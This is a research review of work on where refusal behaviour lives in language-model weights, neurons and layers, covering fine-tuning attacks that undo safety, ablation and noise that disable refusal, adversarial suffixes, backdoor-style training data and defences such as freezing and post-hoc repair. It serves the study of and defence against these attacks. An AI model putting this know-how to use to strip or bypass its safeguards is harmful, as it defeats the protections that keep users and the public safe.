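# Locating safety in the weights of language models: critical parameters, neurons and layers

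## Why might a model's safety depend on a small share of its weights?

Safety alignment is the training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. This training changes the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine what it writes. Since 2024, researchers have asked whether refusal depends on a small, identifiable share of the weights, a "safety region", and whether protecting that region would keep a model safe when somebody trains it further. Almost all the experiments use open models, whose weights anyone can download, with roughly 2 to 13 billion weights. It is unknown whether the findings apply to much larger commercial models.

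### Weights, neurons and layers

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix W turns a list of numbers x, which represents the text so far, into a new list Wx for the next stage of the computation. A weight is one entry in a matrix, and a neuron is a whole row or column. Setting a row to zero removes one of the matrix's outputs, and setting a column to zero cuts off one of its inputs. A layer is a much larger unit, a complete transformer block with an attention part that carries information between positions in the text and a feed-forward part that works on each position separately. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta used throughout this literature, has about 7 billion weights in 32 layers.

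Researchers have looked for safety regions at the scale of parameters, neurons and layers. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* that the field has no consensus on which scale is right. The terminology is also unsettled. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which opened this line of work, uses "neuron" to mean a single weight.

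### How a model learns to refuse, and what fine-tuning changes

A model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. This pretraining gives the model its knowledge and most of its skill, but does not reliably teach it to refuse. Developers then align the model by training it on examples of good answers, including refusals, and often continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards the kinds of answers that human raters prefer.

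Alignment can change a model only slightly. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared how aligned models and their pretrained versions predicted each token of harmful answers, and found that the predictions differed mostly over the first few tokens. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful output for 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions, but for only 2.1% when they forced its answers to open with "I apologize, but I cannot". At least in the Llama and Gemma models they studied, much of what alignment adds is a strong tendency to begin answers to harmful requests with an apology.

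Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, such as a company's customer-service transcripts. It changes the model's weights, θ, by an amount Δθ that makes the answers in the new dataset more probable. It does this in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. LoRA, a very common method that needs less computing power, keeps each original matrix W fixed and trains a small addition to it, so the model uses W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a LoRA "rank" of 16, the addition has about 131,000 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the original, but it still affects how the model processes every input that passes through the matrix.

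### How little training it takes to undo refusal

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed early on, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, that fine-tuning on a few examples can weaken a model's safety training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on pairs of harmful instructions and harmful answers, then tested them on 330 other harmful instructions from 11 categories. Ten training examples raised the share of maximally harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a cost of less than $0.20, and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama, in five gradient steps. With a hundred examples, the share reached 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama.

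Ten hand-written conversations with no toxic content, which trained the models to present themselves as an "absolutely obedient agent", weakened safety about as much as the harmful pairs did. More troubling for ordinary users, a single pass through Alpaca, a standard set of everyday instructions and answers, raised the rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama. Users can therefore weaken a model's safety without meaning to, and a filter on the training data would have nothing to remove.

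Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned two models on only 100 Alpaca examples. The attack success rate, meaning the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also selected the 100 examples whose effect on the Llama model's weights least resembled that of harmful data, and training on these still raised its rate to 52.7%. Deliberately harmful data has this effect even with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train six models of 7 to 14 billion weights on 100 harmful examples each. Models that had refused at least 91% of harmful requests refused at most 6% after this training.

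When the training data are harmless, how much safety a model loses depends a good deal on how it is trained. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples left the unmodified Llama model with an attack success rate of 2.4%, slightly lower than before, while LoRA on 5,000 examples raised the rate to 44.8%. Qwen reached only 9.1% under the same treatment. Benign fine-tuning therefore destroys safety in some very ordinary training runs, but not in general.

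The problem is especially difficult for open models because the developer cannot control what happens to them after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the undoing of safety fine-tuning as one reason safeguards on open models are easier to remove, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* names resistance to harmful fine-tuning as a key goal. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), methods for building in this resistance are promising but have so far been hard to make robust.

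### From fragile refusal to the idea of a safety region

Refusal may depend on a few weights that do little else, which Wei and colleagues offered as a possible explanation of why fine-tuning attacks work with so little training. A handful of training steps removes refusal but does much less damage to the model's other abilities. In Guo and colleagues' 100-example runs, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 69% to 55% for Llama and from 74% to 70% for Qwen. Ten safety examples were then enough to return attack success to 0% after a 100-example run. If refusal depended on weights throughout the model, one would expect it to be harder to remove on its own and harder to restore.

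Anyone who knew which weights carried refusal could also protect them during fine-tuning by freezing them (holding them fixed), and the model could still learn the new task through its other weights. Unlike a data filter, this defence would not depend on recognising bad training examples, but it depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the training. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can impose a freeze and an honest user can adopt one, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train without it.

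The removal of refusal by a short fine-tuning run does not establish that refusal depends on a small share of the weights. Full fine-tuning moves all the weights a little, so a short run shows that a small change is enough to remove refusal, but not how many weights had to change. General ability also does not always survive fine-tuning. In Guo and colleagues' study, Llama's MMLU score after full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples was 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

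Safety can also be fragile under fine-tuning without depending on a special set of weights. If alignment mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, as Qi, Panda and colleagues argue, then fine-tuning only has to change how answers begin. They found that training error and gradients were largest at those positions, and that six gradient steps on harmful examples raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%. A behaviour that is shallow in this sense can still involve weights throughout the network. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain fragility through the model's output probabilities. They split the effect of fine-tuning into a part driven by the new data and a "rebound" away from the model's current state, which is stronger when earlier training has concentrated the model on a narrow range of answers. Neither account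 rules out a safety region, but they make fragility alone weak evidence for one, so the case has to come from experiments on the weights themselves.

### Three claims about a safety region

Those experiments test different things, and papers often let one result stand in for another. Call the candidate region R.

The weakest claim is that R is necessary for refusal. Researchers usually test this by ablation, setting the weights in R to zero and checking whether the model starts answering harmful requests. A positive result doesn't show that R is specific to refusal. As Wei and colleagues point out, a model must understand a request for help with fraud before it can decline it, so the weights that handle comprehension are necessary for refusal as well as for the model's other tasks.

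So there is a second claim, that R serves only refusal. To test it, the experimenter ablates R and checks whether utility, the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks, stays about the same. If both claims hold, removing R gives a model that is still capable but no longer refuses.

For defence, the important claim is that protecting R is enough to preserve refusal. The test is to freeze R, fine-tune all the other weights, and then measure refusal. Success in the first two tests does not guarantee success in this one. Even if refusal depends on R and R serves only refusal, fine-tuning may still produce harmful answers by changing weights outside R. Wei and colleagues reported that freezing gave little protection. Lee and colleagues cite a precedent from research on factual knowledge, where the layer at which a tracing method locates a fact is not the best layer at which to edit it.

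Li and colleagues propose criteria that partly match these claims. Their "locality" is the second claim. Their "reliability" requires that changing or constraining the region affects the model's safety behaviour, and it covers both ablating the region and freezing it during harmful fine-tuning. It therefore combines the first and third claims, which is unfortunate because a region can pass one test and fail the other. They also require that different sets of harmful prompts lead to the same region.

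### Measuring the loss of safety

All of these tests depend on counting refusals. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. Measuring it is not straightforward, because a person or a program has to decide what counts as an answer.

The method that takes the least computation looks for stock phrases such as "I am sorry" and scores any response without one as a successful attack. Wei and colleagues measured safety this way. The alternative is a judge, a second language model that reads the request and the response. Qi, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and reported the share rated 5. Others use Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. The two approaches measure different things. Lee and colleagues applied both phrase matching and Llama Guard to 91,090 responses to harmful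 prompts and got conflicting results for 9,653 of them. In 92% of these cases, the response contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. A response that explains why fraud is illegal and gives no instructions would fall into that group.

Judges also make mistakes, particularly with damaged models. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune four models of 1 to 8 billion weights on five harmless datasets, then tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts. Models trained on datasets that call for one-letter or one-word answers sometimes replied to the unsafe prompts with a single letter, and Llama Guard marked many of those replies unsafe. Qwen-3-8B appeared to go from 6.8% harmful responses to 35.8% after training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The researchers' reading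 of outputs from the Qwen models suggested that such jumps came from incoherent replies and an unreliable judge.

The choice of test questions can reverse a conclusion. After fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one of the study's four benchmarks and less safe on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that harmfulness tended to rise in the first passes through the data and fall again later, so both 8-billion-weight models generally finished near their starting level. Guo and colleagues report much more damage. The two studies differ in training method, data, test questions and judge, and their disagreement is a good reason to distrust any single figure for how much fine-tuning on harmless data damages safety.

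Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing training settings by performance on the task the fine-tuning is meant to teach, as a practitioner would, and reporting the coherence of the responses alongside the safety score. This advice matters even more for work on safety regions, because zeroing weights can break a model outright. A model that produces gibberish produces no refusal phrases, so its attack success rate under phrase matching is near 100%. A utility score is needed to distinguish it from a model that has lost only its refusals.

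Defences also need to be tested for whether the model can still learn, because a method that prevents learning will preserve refusals too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested Safe LoRA, which adjusts a LoRA update after training to keep it in line with the original alignment. In the safest version of Llama-3.1-8B that it produced, harmful responses fell from 6.9% to 2.5%, but accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 68% to 50%. A defence can also cause over-refusal, where the model rejects harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. One repair that Lee and colleagues tried restored refusal of harmful prompts to 98%, but had an over-refusal rate of 66%.

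## How are safety-critical weights, neurons and layers found?

To locate a safety region, researchers usually run harmful requests through an aligned model, score each part of the model by how much the response depends on it, and keep the highest-scoring parts as the candidate region. They then damage the region and measure what the model loses. The main difficulty is excluding the parts that handle comprehension, because they also score highly on harmful requests.

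### Scoring single weights

Wei and colleagues took their scores from research on pruning, the practice of deleting unimportant weights to make a model smaller. Their main score, SNIP, estimates how much the model's error would change if a single weight were zero. For a request paired with an answer, the error (or loss) is

L = −log p(answer | request),

which is small when the model considers that answer probable. The gradient of the loss is the rate at which it changes as the weight changes. Setting a weight to zero moves it by its full size, so the loss changes by roughly the size of the weight times the gradient:

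SNIP score of W = average over the examples of |W × gradient of L with respect to W|.

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1, while a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 2 scores only 0.02 because it is already close to zero. Taking the absolute value before averaging lets a weight score highly even if it lowers the loss on some examples and raises it on others. The score is a linear estimate for one weight at a time, so it can miss the effect of removing more than a hundred million weights together, which is one reason the ablation tests matter.

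Wei and colleagues also tried a simpler score called Wanda, which multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the inputs it receives. It measures the weight's effect on the matrix's immediate output instead of on the final loss, and needs no gradient.

The same formula measures importance for safety or for utility, depending on the examples used. The safety examples were Llama-2-7B-Chat's own refusals of 420 instructions from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The utility examples came from a cleaned version of Alpaca, with anything related to safety filtered out. A sample of 128 request-answer pairs was enough to compute a score. Using only the opening words of each refusal worked about as well as using all of it, which fits the evidence that alignment acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer.

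### Subtracting the weights that serve utility

Wei and colleagues ranked the weights within each row of a matrix separately. Take a row of ten weights and mark the top three on each dataset. Suppose weights 2, 5 and 9 have the highest safety scores, and weights 2, 5 and 7 have the highest utility scores. Weights 2 and 5 matter for refusals but also for ordinary answers, so only weight 9 counts as safety-critical. This is a set difference:

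S(p, q) = (top q% for safety) − (top p% for utility).

In the real model, when Wei and colleagues set both p and q to 5%, the set difference left 2.41% of the weights. This step therefore discarded just over half of the top safety weights because they were also top utility weights.

To test the result, they removed the weights and ran the model on 100 other AdvBench instructions. With the best settings, removing between 2% and 3% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's weights raised the attack success rate from about zero to between 70% and 92%. Average accuracy on six ordinary benchmarks fell from 58% to between 51% and 53%. Removing the top safety weights without taking the set difference also ended refusals, but accuracy fell to about 35%.

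A model that guessed would score about 37.5% on these benchmarks, because three of the six are two-way choices and the others usually offer four options. At 35%, the model has lost essentially all the ability that the benchmarks measure, so the fact that it no longer refuses means little. The set difference clearly does better, but the model still loses about a third of its advantage over guessing when its accuracy falls from 58% to 51%. Wei and colleagues call utility "largely unaffected", which is generous for the 7-billion-weight model.

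How large the region appears also depends on whether the test uses plain requests or deliberate attacks. When Wei and colleagues removed less than 1% of the weights, Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused most plain requests, with attack success between 6% and 21%. Resistance to deliberate attacks broke down much sooner. One such attack appends an adversarial suffix, which is text optimised to prevent a refusal. The suffixes in the study never worked on the intact Llama-2-13B-Chat. After less than 1% of its weights were removed, they worked on at least 82% of requests, while plain requests succeeded at most 30% of the time.

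### Removing directions instead of weights

Wei and colleagues also divided each matrix in a different way. One can treat a matrix's output, which is 4,096 numbers long in many of Llama-2-7B-Chat's matrices, as a point in a space with that many dimensions. When the model writes refusals, these points vary much more along some directions than along others. The low-rank method, ActSVD, finds the most important directions with a standard technique called singular value decomposition, once for the safety examples and once for the utility examples. The part to remove is

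ΔW = (I − Πᵤ) Πₛ W.

Πₛ keeps only the part of the output along the top safety directions, and I − Πᵤ then removes any of that part along the top utility directions. If the safety direction pointed north-east on a map and the utility direction pointed north, only the eastward part would remain, and the researchers would subtract it from the model. This orthogonal projection serves the same purpose as the set difference.

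The projection separated safety from utility more cleanly in the smaller model than in Llama-2-13B-Chat. In the smaller model, removing six safety directions while sparing the top 96 utility directions raised attack success to 71% and left accuracy at 58%. Without the projection, removing just the most important safety direction cut accuracy to 38%, about the level of guessing. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, the settings that kept accuracy at 60% or more raised attack success on plain requests only to between 30% and 41%. A setting that raised it to 91% cut accuracy to 52%.

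### Neurons that matter for every harmful request

Neurons, as whole rows or columns, are a coarser unit than weights. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, measured a neuron's importance by switching it off and observing how far the layer's output moved. If h(x) is the layer's output for request x, and h₋ₙ(x) is the output with neuron N switched off, then

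importance of N for x = ‖h₋ₙ(x) − h(x)‖,

the length of the difference between the two lists of numbers. A neuron is active for a request if its importance exceeds a threshold. The safety neurons are those that are active for every harmful request in the identification dataset. If one request activates neurons 1, 4 and 6 and another activates 4, 6 and 9, then only 4 and 6 remain, and each further request can only shorten the list. In the released code, according to Li and colleagues, a fixed number of top-scoring neurons per matrix takes the place of the threshold.

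Testing neurons one at a time would be extremely slow, so Zhao and colleagues calculated the effects in parallel. For the feed-forward part of a layer, they computed each neuron's contribution to the output directly. For the attention part, they approximated each neuron's contribution by the change in how strongly each position in the text attends to the others.

Unlike SNIP, this score needs no example answers, because it depends only on how the model processes the request. The basic procedure also uses no harmless requests, so it would not exclude a neuron that the model needs for every request. The evidence that these neurons are specific to safety therefore comes entirely from the ablation. Zhao and colleagues switched off about 0.5% of the neurons in each of three models and compared the result with switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives average attack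 success on three sets of harmful prompts, and average accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Attack success: intact | Random neurons off | Safety neurons off | Accuracy: intact | Random neurons off | Safety neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.2% | 6.0% | 87.2% | 36.5% | 35.6% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 19.0% | 21.9% | 82.8% | 70.6% | 68.4% | 67.6% |
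| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.7% | 38.6% | 86.5% | 51.4% | 51.5% | 50.3% |

This is stronger evidence of a separable region than the weight-level result, because accuracy barely changed. Llama-2-7B-Chat's GSM8K score fell only from 24.8% to 21.9%, and solving those problems requires writing out several steps of reasoning, so the model had not simply become incoherent. The random control is weak, however, because most neurons have little influence on any given output. A random selection will usually do less damage than one chosen for its large effects. Neurons that matter consistently for harmless requests would be a better comparison.

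As Zhao and colleagues switched off more neurons, attack success rose suddenly at about 0.3% of neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 0.15% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.1% in Mistral. Switching off the safety neurons in just the first 10 layers almost completely destroyed refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct took 16 layers. When they started from the last layer and worked backwards, refusal survived until nearly all the safety neurons were off. The early safety neurons therefore seem necessary for refusal, and they can largely sustain it without the later ones.

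In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 77% of the safety neurons were in the attention parts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that recognising a threat depends more on understanding the request, which they associate with attention, than on recalling facts, which they associate with the feed-forward parts. Wei and colleagues had found that safety and utility overlap least in the feed-forward parts. The two findings are compatible, since the attention parts could contain most of the safety neurons even if the safety weights that are easiest to separate from utility are in the feed-forward parts.

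Zhao and colleagues also repeated the search with harmful requests in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. The sets of safety neurons for any two languages typically overlapped by less than 30%. The researchers take this to explain why safety training in English transfers poorly to other languages. The low overlap also means that any set of safety neurons is specific to the prompts used to find it.

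### Layers where harmful and harmless requests diverge

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Shen Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) looked for whole layers, starting from the model's internal representations instead of its weights. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers, called a hidden vector, for every position in the text. The vector at the last position draws on the whole request, and the model uses it to choose the first token of its answer. If the model treats harmful and harmless requests differently, their last-position vectors should start to differ at some layer.

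The researchers compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. At each layer, they measured the similarity between pairs of normal requests and between pairs made of one normal and one harmful request. In four aligned models, a clear gap between the two kinds of pair appeared in the middle layers. They found no such gap in the pretrained versions of three of the models (the developer of the fourth, Phi-3-mini, had not released one). This comparison ties the gap to alignment rather than simply to the difference in subject matter between normal and harmful requests.

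The gap gives only a rough range of layers, so the researchers used over-refusal to find the boundaries. They multiplied the weights in a candidate range by a factor slightly above 1 and counted how many of 721 harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, the model now refused. Then they extended the range by one layer and counted again. The count should rise if the new layer contributes to safety. If it doesn't, amplifying it dilutes the influence of the safety layers, and the count should stop rising.

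Gahyun Baek's seminar slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* list the final ranges as layers 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 11 in Gemma-2B and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this is nine of the 32 layers, so the region contains far more than a few per cent of the weights. It is probably best understood as the part of the network where the model detects harmful intent, and not every weight in it may serve safety.

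The evidence for safety layers is also less direct, because a layer can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without contributing to refusal. Wei and colleagues had earlier trained a simple classifier on the output of each of Llama-2-7B-Chat's 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up the attention parts. The classifier told harmful instructions from harmless ones with more than 95% accuracy for about half of the heads, and with 78% accuracy for the worst head. Yet removing the highest-scoring heads separated safety from utility less well than the set difference did. Information about harmfulness is available almost everywhere in the model, including places on which refusal does not specifically depend.

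The scaling step partly addresses this objection because it tests how changing the weights affects the model's behavior. Shen Li and colleagues also found that scaling the layers down made the models less safe. But they set the layer boundaries by counting refusals of harmless prompts, which may not exactly track refusals of harmful ones. Baek lists the small number of models and the small in-house prompt set as limitations, and Li and colleagues later could not reproduce the layer ranges.

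### Scoring weights by the judged safety of answers

SNIP measures how much a weight affects the probability of particular refusal texts, which is only a stand-in for safety. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, replaced it with a score called Expected Safety Impact (ESI). They let the model answer harmful requests in its own words and had a judge model, Llama Guard 3, estimate the probability that each answer was safe. The average of these probabilities is S, the model's expected safety. The score of a weight θ is

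ESI = |σ × gradient of S with respect to θ|,

where σ is a standard deviation that represents how far the weight is likely to move.

The gradient is hard to compute because a model writes by choosing one token at a time, and these choices do not change smoothly with the weights. Qi, Wu and colleagues therefore replaced each chosen token with a weighted blend of all possible tokens, in which one token dominates. The judge's rating then changes smoothly with the weights, so the researchers can compute its gradient with respect to each weight.

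The other difference from SNIP is the size of the imagined change. SNIP multiplies the gradient by the weight itself, which estimates the effect of deleting the weight. Fine-tuning shifts weights slightly instead of deleting them, and σ is meant to reflect the size of those shifts. Qi, Wu and colleagues compute σ from a single copy of the model, which contains only one value of each weight, so σ can only describe the spread of values within a group of weights. Using it this way is reasonable, but it assumes that the spread indicates how far fine-tuning would move each weight, which σ doesn't directly measure.

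To test the score, they added random noise to the highest-scoring weights instead of setting them to zero. Noise on the top 1% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's weights raised attack success from 15.3% to 59.1% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The same amount of noise raised it to 37.6% when they chose the weights by SNIP, 28.5% when they used Zhao and colleagues' neuron score, and 15.6% when they chose at random. The results were similar for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, which is much larger than the models usually studied in this literature. Its attack success rose from 16.2% to 56.3%.

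This test is more convincing than phrase matching on AdvBench for two reasons. The identification prompts came from AdvBench and the test prompts from other collections, so the scores had to generalise. GPT-4o also judged the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if the model fully carried out the harmful request, so gibberish did not count. But the comparison ranks the methods only by attack success, so it supports the claim that refusal depends on these weights without showing how much they also matter for ordinary tasks.

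Qi, Wu and colleagues then added up the scores in each layer to map where the critical weights lie. In dense models, which use all their weights for every token, the scores were highest in the middle layers, particularly in the value matrices, which determine what information attention passes from one position in the text to another.

In mixture-of-experts models, the critical weights were in different places, mostly in the experts of the late layers. The feed-forward part of each layer in these models consists of many separate "experts", and the model sends each token through only a few of them. Adding noise to the critical weights also had a smaller effect. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, noise on the top 1% of weights raised attack success on HarmBench from 3.2% to 24.2%, and noise on the top 5% raised it to 36.2%. Either refusal depends on a larger share of the weights in that model, or the score is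 worse at finding the ones that matter.

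## Does freezing or repairing them keep a fine-tuned model safe?

The earliest freezing experiment suggested that freezing safety-critical weights is not enough to keep a fine-tuned model safe. Several later studies report success from freezing larger or differently chosen regions. Other researchers have tried placing refusal where later training is less likely to disrupt it, or repairing the model after fine-tuning.

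### Freezing individual weights

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca. In each run, they froze the weights with the highest safety scores and trained the others. The table gives the attack success rate on plain harmful requests after fine-tuning.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
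| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Removing about 3% of the weights had been enough to end most refusals, yet freezing three times as many did nothing to preserve them. Freezing more weights helped when the model trained on only 10 examples. With 100 examples, attack success was still 89%, down from 94%, with two-thirds of the model frozen. Each figure comes from 100 test requests, so the drop is only five requests and could be chance.

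Even the improvement with 10 examples is weak evidence that the frozen weights were the right ones. Freezing two-thirds of a model's weights limits how much fine-tuning can change it, so freezing a random two-thirds might also have slowed the loss of refusal. The comparison did not test this. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights.

The test was harsh, though. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 examples without freezing anything, it gave harmful responses to 94% of requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues had trained the same model on all of Alpaca in a single pass and found harmful responses to only 16.1%. Differences in scoring may explain part of the gap, and training settings probably matter too. Freezing might work better in a milder, more typical fine-tuning run.

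### Freezing whole layers and neurons

Shen Li and colleagues, who located a block of "safety layers" in the middle of four aligned models, reached a much more favourable result by freezing the entire block. Their method in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* is called Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT). They tested it with four kinds of training data:

- normal data, with no attack intended;
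- an implicit attack, whose examples are not openly harmful;
- a backdoor attack, which trains the model to misbehave when a trigger appears in the request;
- openly harmful data.

According to Baek's slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, SPPFT gave a much lower rate of harmful responses than full fine-tuning, with similar performance on the task.

The number of frozen weights cannot explain why this worked and the earlier freeze did not. The nine safety layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat hold about 27% of the model's weights. Wei and colleagues froze nearly 29% in one run and saw no benefit with 50 or 100 fine-tuning examples.

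The two methods distribute the frozen weights differently. Wei and colleagues ranked weights within each row of a matrix, so a freeze of this size leaves about 70% of the weights in every matrix free to change, and fine-tuning can still alter how every matrix processes a harmful request. SPPFT freezes every weight in nine consecutive layers, so given the same input, those layers compute exactly what they did before. Fine-tuning can alter only the input they receive from the first five layers and what the later layers do with their output. If the model recognises harmful intent in the middle layers, freezing those layers completely should protect that recognition better than freezing some of the weights in every matrix.

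This explanation is plausible, but the two studies used different training data and test requests, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the layout. Baek also notes that the researchers did not test SPPFT against strong and varied jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. When Wei and colleagues removed weights, resistance to deliberate attacks broke down well before refusal of plain requests did, so a fine-tuned model could pass a test with plain requests and still be much easier to attack than the original.

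The proposers of the Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis report success with a far smaller freeze. Their hypothesis is that alignment mainly teaches a model to choose between answering and refusing, which would be a simple enough decision for a small part of the network to carry. They used ablation to sort a model's components into four groups:

- exclusive safety units, which matter only for safety;
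- exclusive utility units, which matter only for ordinary tasks;
- complex units, which matter for both;
- redundant units, which matter for neither.

Freezing certain safety-critical components, 7.5% of the total, let the model keep its safety while it adapted to new tasks. Redundant units made up 20% of a pretrained model, and using them for alignment reduced the "alignment tax", the loss of general ability that alignment can cause.

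The 7.5% figure is hard to reconcile with the finding that freezing 9.6% of individual weights made no difference. The choice of unit may explain the discrepancy. The proposers conclude that safety is organised by neuron. If a neuron is a row of a weight matrix, freezing it preserves how one of the matrix's outputs responds to its inputs. When only a few weights in the row are frozen, training can still change that output through the others. Freezing neurons would then be a small-scale version of freezing the solid block in SPPFT. Settling the matter would require comparing the two kinds of freeze on the same model with the same training data, which no experiment has done.

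### Training only the safety neurons

SN-Tune, a method from Zhao and colleagues, trains only the safety neurons they identified, using about 50 examples of refusals, and freezes the rest of the model. It aims to strengthen refusal without changing the neurons that support other abilities.

Later fine-tuning could still undo the gain, because some safety neurons also serve general ability and training on an ordinary task is likely to change them. A second version, RSN-Tune, therefore builds refusal only into the safety neurons that general ability does not need. Zhao and colleagues then trained the models on the GSM8K mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful. Llama-2's harmful score afterwards was 26 with RSN-Tune and 41 without it, and Mistral's was 41 with it and 79 without. Separating the two sets of neurons clearly helps, but Mistral's score of 41 is still far from safe.

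NeST, a 2026 method, groups safety neurons that behave alike and trains one shared update for each group while the rest of the model stays frozen. Across 10 open models, it reduced the average attack success rate from 44.5% to 4.4% with only 0.44 million trainable parameters.

Qi, Wu and colleagues found something similar with individual weights, which they selected using their Expected Safety Impact score. Their Safety Enhancement Tuning trains 1% of a model's weights on safe answers, and 100 training steps reduced the attack success rates of unaligned models by over 50%. So training a small set of weights can be an efficient way to add refusal. But given the RSN-Tune results, that refusal may not survive further training.

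### Repairing the model after fine-tuning

A provider can also let fine-tuning run without restrictions and repair the finished model. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, proposed a repair that needs no further training, for companies that fine-tune models on customer data, some of which may be harmful. The method works on LoRA weights, the small trainable additions to each matrix, and has four steps.

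The researchers begin by building a reference model that is safer than the original. They take the LoRA weights from ordinary supervised training, W₀, and the weights after preference alignment, Wₐ, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They then continue in the same direction:

Wₑ = Wₐ + β(Wₐ − W₀).

If alignment moved a weight from 0.10 to 0.14 and β is 0.5, the reference model's weight is 0.16. This assumes that the difference between the weights before and after alignment represents safety, so a larger difference means a safer model.

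Next, Yi and colleagues locate the safety region in the reference model. They use a low-rank method like that of Wei and colleagues to find the directions that matter most when the model writes refusals, and keep the largest 20% of entries in the resulting matrices. They call these entries neurons, although each entry is a single weight.

They then measure the damage to each layer by computing the cosine similarity between its safety region in the reference model and the same region in the fine-tuned model. A low similarity means that fine-tuning has changed the region a lot. They select layers for repair at random, with probabilities based on the similarity ranking, so that the most damaged layers are the most likely to be repaired.

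The last step replaces the safety weights in the selected layers with those of the reference model. All other weights keep their fine-tuned values, which is meant to preserve the new skill.

Yi and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B, which they had aligned with 2,000 preference examples. They fine-tuned it to judge the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sort news articles by topic (AG News) and solve maths word problems (GSM8K). They used 1,000 training examples, 5% of them harmful, and assessed the responses to harmful requests with a moderation model. The table compares NLSR with Safe LoRA, which corrects whole layers, and with no repair.

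| Task | Harmful responses: no repair | Safe LoRA | NLSR | Task accuracy: no repair | Safe LoRA | NLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56.6% | 52.1% | 20.4% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| AG News | 55.7% | 48.5% | 19.7% | 88.8% | 75.7% | 87.8% |
| GSM8K | 53.2% | 45.0% | 15.4% | 51.0% | 27.2% | 55.6% |

The accuracy figures are the best argument for working below the level of layers. Safe LoRA lost almost half of the model's accuracy on mathematics for a modest gain in safety, while NLSR removed most of the harmful responses with little or no loss of accuracy. NLSR also worked when a larger share of the training data was harmful. With 30% harmful examples in the SST-2 data, it reduced harmful responses from 73.8% to 27.3%.

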